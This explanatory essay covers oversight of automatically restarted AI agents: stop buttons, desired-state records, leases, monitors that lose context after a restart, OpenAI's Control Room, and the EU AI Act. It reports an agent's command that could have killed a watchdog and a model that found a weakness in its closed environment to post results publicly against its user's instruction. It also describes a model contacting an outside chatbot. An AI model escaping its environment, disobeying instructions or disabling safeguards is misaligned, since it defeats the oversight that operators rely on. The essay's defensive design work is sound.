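The watchdog may also not be working, and the agent can cause this without intending to disable a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that issued a command to kill every process its account was allowed to kill, after all its earlier commands had hung. The command timed out before it ran, but it would also have killed any watchdog running on the same machine under the same account. The agent was probably only trying to clear the hung commands.

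The stop channel has to cover every route the agent can use to act. Qin and colleagues prove that no action can bypass their system, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from that system. If the ticket agent can find an old bank password in a settings file, it has a second route to the bank, and a proof of this kind no longer applies.

Finally, T has to include the whole delay. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to its models within 35 seconds. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin when the stop instruction arrives, after a person or system has detected the problem and decided to act.

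Those earlier stages can take much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security limits, it expected its teams to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both stages took the full time, the job would run for about an hour, and the final 35 seconds would be less than 1% of the delay. A monitor can shorten the delay by ordering the stop itself. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this is now possible during the training of OpenAI's most advanced models.

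### Why recovery isn't oversight

The watchdog's guarantee does not cover human oversight. A restart satisfies the guarantee even if the stop button still points to the old process, as in the earlier example.

Engineers have often built recovery without a way for people to take over. Qin and colleagues compared their system with six earlier approaches, only one of which had an interface for human override, and that interface was partial. Another of the six, Simplex, lets a simple, trusted controller override a more capable but less thoroughly checked one. They credit Simplex with monitoring and recovery, but not with an interface for human override.

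Restarting an agent from a checkpoint can also undo decisions people made after the checkpoint was saved. If a staff member forbade an action at midnight, restoring a checkpoint from 11:50 p.m. must not allow it again. The operator should therefore store these decisions outside the state that recovery rolls back.

### Seeing what the agent does

Staff need a log that covers both the old and the new copy of the agent. Suppose the old copy kept its log inside its container and the supervisor replaced the container at 3:10 a.m. The new log starts at 3:10 and contains no errors, so staff who read it in the morning see no sign that anything went wrong.

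To prevent this, the runtime can send each entry to a separate server that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for the records of agents in training. The supervisor should use the same log to record when and why it restarted the agent, and from which checkpoint. It should also notify someone of the restart so that they know to look into it.

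Monitors also have to keep working after a restart. A monitor may still be connected to the old process, in which case it receives no data and raises no alarm. It may also lose its count. If an agent crashes after every 90 steps and each restart resets the step counter to zero, the counter never reaches a limit of 100.

A restart can cause a similar problem for monitors that judge a whole run. OpenAI built one because each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. If a restart opens a new session and the monitor reads one session at a time, it sees the sequence in two parts, each of which may look harmless. The monitor should therefore keep its records by task rather than by session. The supervisor can also block the restarted agent's tools until the monitor confirms that it is receiving the agent's actions.

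### Correcting the agent

Suppose the ticket agent may pay at most $500 in refunds per night and the runtime keeps the total in memory. Each restart sets the total back to zero, so after r restarts the agent may have paid up to

(r + 1) × $500

With three restarts, that is $2,000. A restart can also remove other limits. If staff blocked all address changes at 1 a.m. and the new copy loads its normal settings at 3:10, it can change addresses again. A restart should never give an agent more permissions than it had before, so both the total and the block should be kept in the gateway through which the agent reaches the bank and the customer records.

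Many systems lose pending approval requests, as the tests of paused runs showed. A withdrawn approval can also take effect again after a restart. Suppose a staff member approves a refund at 2:00, then withdraws the approval at 2:20 after noticing that the refund is for the wrong customer. If the agent crashes at 2:30 and restarts from a checkpoint made at 2:10, the approval will still be valid in the restored state.

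A separate database can prevent both failures by recording the status of every request as waiting, approved, used or withdrawn. The gateway checks the current status immediately before it pays and ignores whatever the agent has stored.

Spoken or typed corrections are the easiest to lose. If the midnight instruction to leave one customer's account alone exists only in the conversation, the ticket agent may stop following it even without a restart. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs and had to train them to retain them better. A restart can remove the instruction entirely, for instance if the latest checkpoint is damaged and the supervisor restores one saved at 11:50 p.m., before the instruction was given.

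The operator can save each correction, with its time and author, in a list outside the agent. The supervisor then gives the whole current list to every new copy, whichever checkpoint it starts from. This also preserves corrections entered while the agent is down.

The list only ensures that the agent receives the instruction. Ordinary code can also enforce some corrections, for example by having the gateway refuse all changes to that customer's account. But no simple program can enforce "be more careful with angry customers", so a correction like that still depends on the model.

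### Stopping the agent and keeping it stopped

Suppose a staff member discovers the wrong addresses at 3:00 a.m. and presses the stop button. The runtime exits, as designed. But the supervisor is set to always restart a missing runtime, and it also works as designed, so ten seconds later a new copy is working on the same records.

The supervisor can't reliably detect a deliberate stop from the way the process ended. On Linux, a process leaves the same exit code whether a person kills it by force or the operating system kills it because memory has run out. Even a supervisor that restarts agents only after failures will therefore restart one that a person had to kill by force.

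Some tools keep a record of manual stops, but a stop may not last through a restart. Docker's "always" policy leaves a container down after someone stops it by hand, but starts it again when Docker itself restarts. An agent stopped at 3:00 could therefore start again when the machine reboots for an update at 4:00. Docker's "unless-stopped" policy keeps the container down even after Docker restarts.

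A more general solution is to store a desired state, an entry that specifies whether the agent should be running. The supervisor compares it with what it finds:

| Desired state | Actual state | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | Nothing |
| Running | Not running | Restarts the agent, within its restart limit |
| Stopped | Running | Stops the agent |
| Stopped | Not running | Nothing |

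A stop order changes the desired state to "stopped", so the restart policy no longer conflicts with the order. The watchdog may also set the desired state to "stopped", but only an authorised person may set it back to "running".

The supervisor could still start a new copy of the agent just after a staff member presses stop. For example, it might read "running" at 3:00:00, the staff member might press stop at 3:00:01, and the new copy might start at 3:00:02. The gateway should therefore check the desired state before allowing each of the agent's actions, so that the new copy can't change anything.

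### Why the desired state belongs outside the agent

If the agent kept the desired state among its own files, a crash could destroy that record, and restoring an older checkpoint would set it back to "running". Two copies of the agent could hold different values. The agent could also delete the record by accident while cleaning up.

Control Room keeps its stop orders in a central service for similar reasons. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an ID from the service and sends it with every request for model output. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, checks with the service whether the job may continue. Once someone stops the job, the engine rejects its requests. OpenAI chose to enforce stops at the engine because its researchers write many different jobs and change them often, whereas all jobs get their model output through a few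 uniform programs.

This design works even if the job's own code is faulty, but it stops only the model. CIOL notes that the research process may keep running without further output. If the ticket agent had already started a script that sends 200 emails, cutting off the model wouldn't stop the script, so the email gateway has to check the stop order too.

Automatic restarts can also bypass a stop order that applies only to one job ID. If the supervisor responds to the stop by starting a new job, that job has a new ID and the order doesn't cover it. An operator who copies the design should attach the order to the task, so that it covers every later job.

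An operator also has to decide what happens when the desired state is unreadable. Control Room is "fail-closed", meaning it denies all requests if the central service is down. As with the refund gateway, this interrupts work. If the service is available 99.9% of the time, the agents that depend on it lose about nine hours a year.

### When contact with people is lost

A restart watchdog acts when the agent stops sending heartbeats. Overseers can lose contact with an agent that is still working normally, for instance because the network between the stop button and the agent has failed. A watchdog on the agent's side of the break may still receive heartbeats, in which case it does nothing.

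Spacecraft engineers have long dealt with this case, because radio is their only way to control a craft after launch. Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software responds as if the craft can no longer receive commands. It tries to restore contact, for example by switching to a backup receiver, puts the craft into a safe state, or does both. A lease similarly ends an agent's permission to act unless the overseer's side renews it.

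| | Restart watchdog | Lease | Command-loss timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal comes from | The agent | The overseer's side | People on Earth |
| Silence suggests | The agent has failed | Nobody can reach the agent | The craft can't receive commands |
| Response | Start the agent again | End its permission to act | Restore contact or enter a safe state |
| Typical false alarm | A long, legitimate step | A network fault while the agent works correctly | Nobody sent a command in time |

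A lease can guarantee when unsupervised activity ends. Let L be the length of the lease and a the longest time that a single action can take. In the worst case, contact breaks immediately after a renewal, and the agent starts its last action just before the lease runs out. Its activity then ends within

L + a

With a 10-minute lease and actions of at most 2 minutes, that is 12 minutes.

The result depends on accurate clocks and on enforcement outside the agent, since a frozen machine may resume and act on an expired lease. A gateway with its own clock would refuse the action. The gateway must also end any action that takes longer than 2 minutes, or the formula no longer holds. Each renewal should give an exact expiry time, because a lease extended by "ten more minutes" ends later if the message arrives late. An email the agent has already scheduled for the next morning will still go out unless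 the gateway also controls the email provider's queue.

The 35-second delay in Control Room works much like a short lease. Because OpenAI handles so many requests, the system stores recent authorisations for a while, and a job can keep running on a stored one after a stop. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Leases cost work whenever contact fails but the agent is healthy. Suppose the ticket agent renews its lease every few seconds and needs 5 minutes to get going again after a lease has expired. In one month, the network fails four times for 30 minutes and 60 times for 2 minutes:

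| Lease | Unsupervised activity ends within | Working time lost | Tickets lost, at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 100 minutes | 20 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 496 minutes | about 99 |

The short failures don't affect the 10-minute lease, but the 1-minute lease expires during every one of them. Shortening the lease therefore makes the limit four times tighter but also makes the agent lose about five times as much work.

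If a program renews the lease, the renewal shows that the stop channel works, but not that anyone is available to use it. Asking a person to renew it every ten minutes would interrupt them six times an hour. An operator can instead use two leases, a short one that a program renews as long as the stop channel works, and a long one that only a person can renew. With a 15-hour lease, staff who leave at 6 p.m. and return at 8 a.m. can renew it at the start and end of each working day. If nobody comes in over the weekend, the agent stops at 9 a.m. on Saturday and stays stopped for 47 hours, until staff return on Monday. The company may decide that this much downtime is acceptable for paying refunds but not for answering tickets.

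### Restart automatically or wait for a person?

The main argument for automatic recovery is that people respond slowly. If the ticket agent crashes at 3:10 a.m. and has to wait for staff, it is down for almost five hours. Suppose it fails after every 20 hours of work, at random times, and staff are present from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day. Waiting for them would add about four hours of downtime to the average failure and reduce availability from 98.4% to about 82%.

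The software people use to oversee an agent can also crash. If the log server or the monitor fails at night and nothing restarts it, the agent must either stop or continue unobserved. Restarting these parts automatically helps people stay in control, provided the parts' records are intact after the restart.

Frequent stops can also weaken oversight. If an agent pauses forty times a night and nearly every pause is a false alarm, staff will start letting it continue without looking. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitoring for long runs cautious, and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection.

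The case for waiting is strongest when nobody knows why the agent failed. An automatic restart is based on the assumption that the cause was temporary. If the agent was doing something harmful, a restart gives it another attempt. OpenAI's long-running model was more persistent than earlier models, which gave up on the same task. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment and then used it to post results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only to an internal channel. Restarting a persistent agent on the same task in the same environment could let it continue where it had failed.

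After incidents like this, OpenAI paused all access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures and improved the safeguards, which no restart policy could have done.

The choice can also be expressed as a comparison of costs. Let h be the probability that an automatic restart causes harm, H the cost of that harm, and W the cost of waiting for a person. Restarting is cheaper on average if

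h < W / H

If the ticket agent's downtime costs $20 an hour, waiting from 3:10 to 8:00 costs about $97. If the likely harm is ten duplicate refunds of $80 each, a restart is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 12%. If the agent was corrupting customer records and the repair would cost $20,000, the probability must be below about 0.5%.

After a crash or stall with a known cause, the risk will usually be below such a limit if the new copy has all the current human decisions and no stop order is in force. After misbehaviour, hardly anyone could show that the risk is below 0.5%, so the agent should stay in its safe state until a person decides. The two policies can also apply to different actions. For example, the ticket agent could resume drafting replies at once but wait for permission to pay refunds.

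### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI has adopted several rules of this kind since July 2026. Its monitor for long runs can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the session and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The company also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. OpenAI tested the new safeguards on situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the test used only a small set of cases, and the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour when the situations were replayed. The low-severity misses included the command to kill every process, although it could have disabled a watchdog.

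In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its attempts. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A watchdog's conditional guarantee could form part of such an argument, along with evidence that each condition holds.

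One proposed rule, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, is close to a command-loss timer. A training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, for example because the person on call was asleep. Several senior managers would also review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November it required an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the safeguards to later stages, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public. It also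 states that the company now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools.

These are rules a company has set for itself, and outsiders can't yet judge how well they work. OpenAI says its monitor discovered a September incident in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, but one success doesn't show how many incidents a monitor misses. CIOL reports that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room or said how many jobs it has stopped or how many false alarms it has raised.

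### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with recovery and oversight in separate articles. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, which includes resilience to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. A restart watchdog can therefore help a company meet this requirement.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to monitor its operation, notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These abilities correspond closely to seeing, correcting and stopping.

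Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, leaves the wording of both articles unchanged but postpones the duties:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
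| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the postponement is meant to ensure the necessary standards and support are available in time.

The amendments also let the European Commission limit specific duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, where other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but this doesn't cover robustness or human oversight. The two articles don't apply directly to products such as cars and aircraft.

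The ticket agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because the Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't include answering customers or paying refunds. If the same company used an agent to assess people's credit applications, both articles would apply from December 2027.

Neither article mentions restarts. But if a supervisor process restarts the agent ten seconds after a person presses the stop button, the company would have difficulty arguing that the button brought the system to a halt. It would have similar difficulty defending a button that stopped working after the first restart, since Article 14 requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use.
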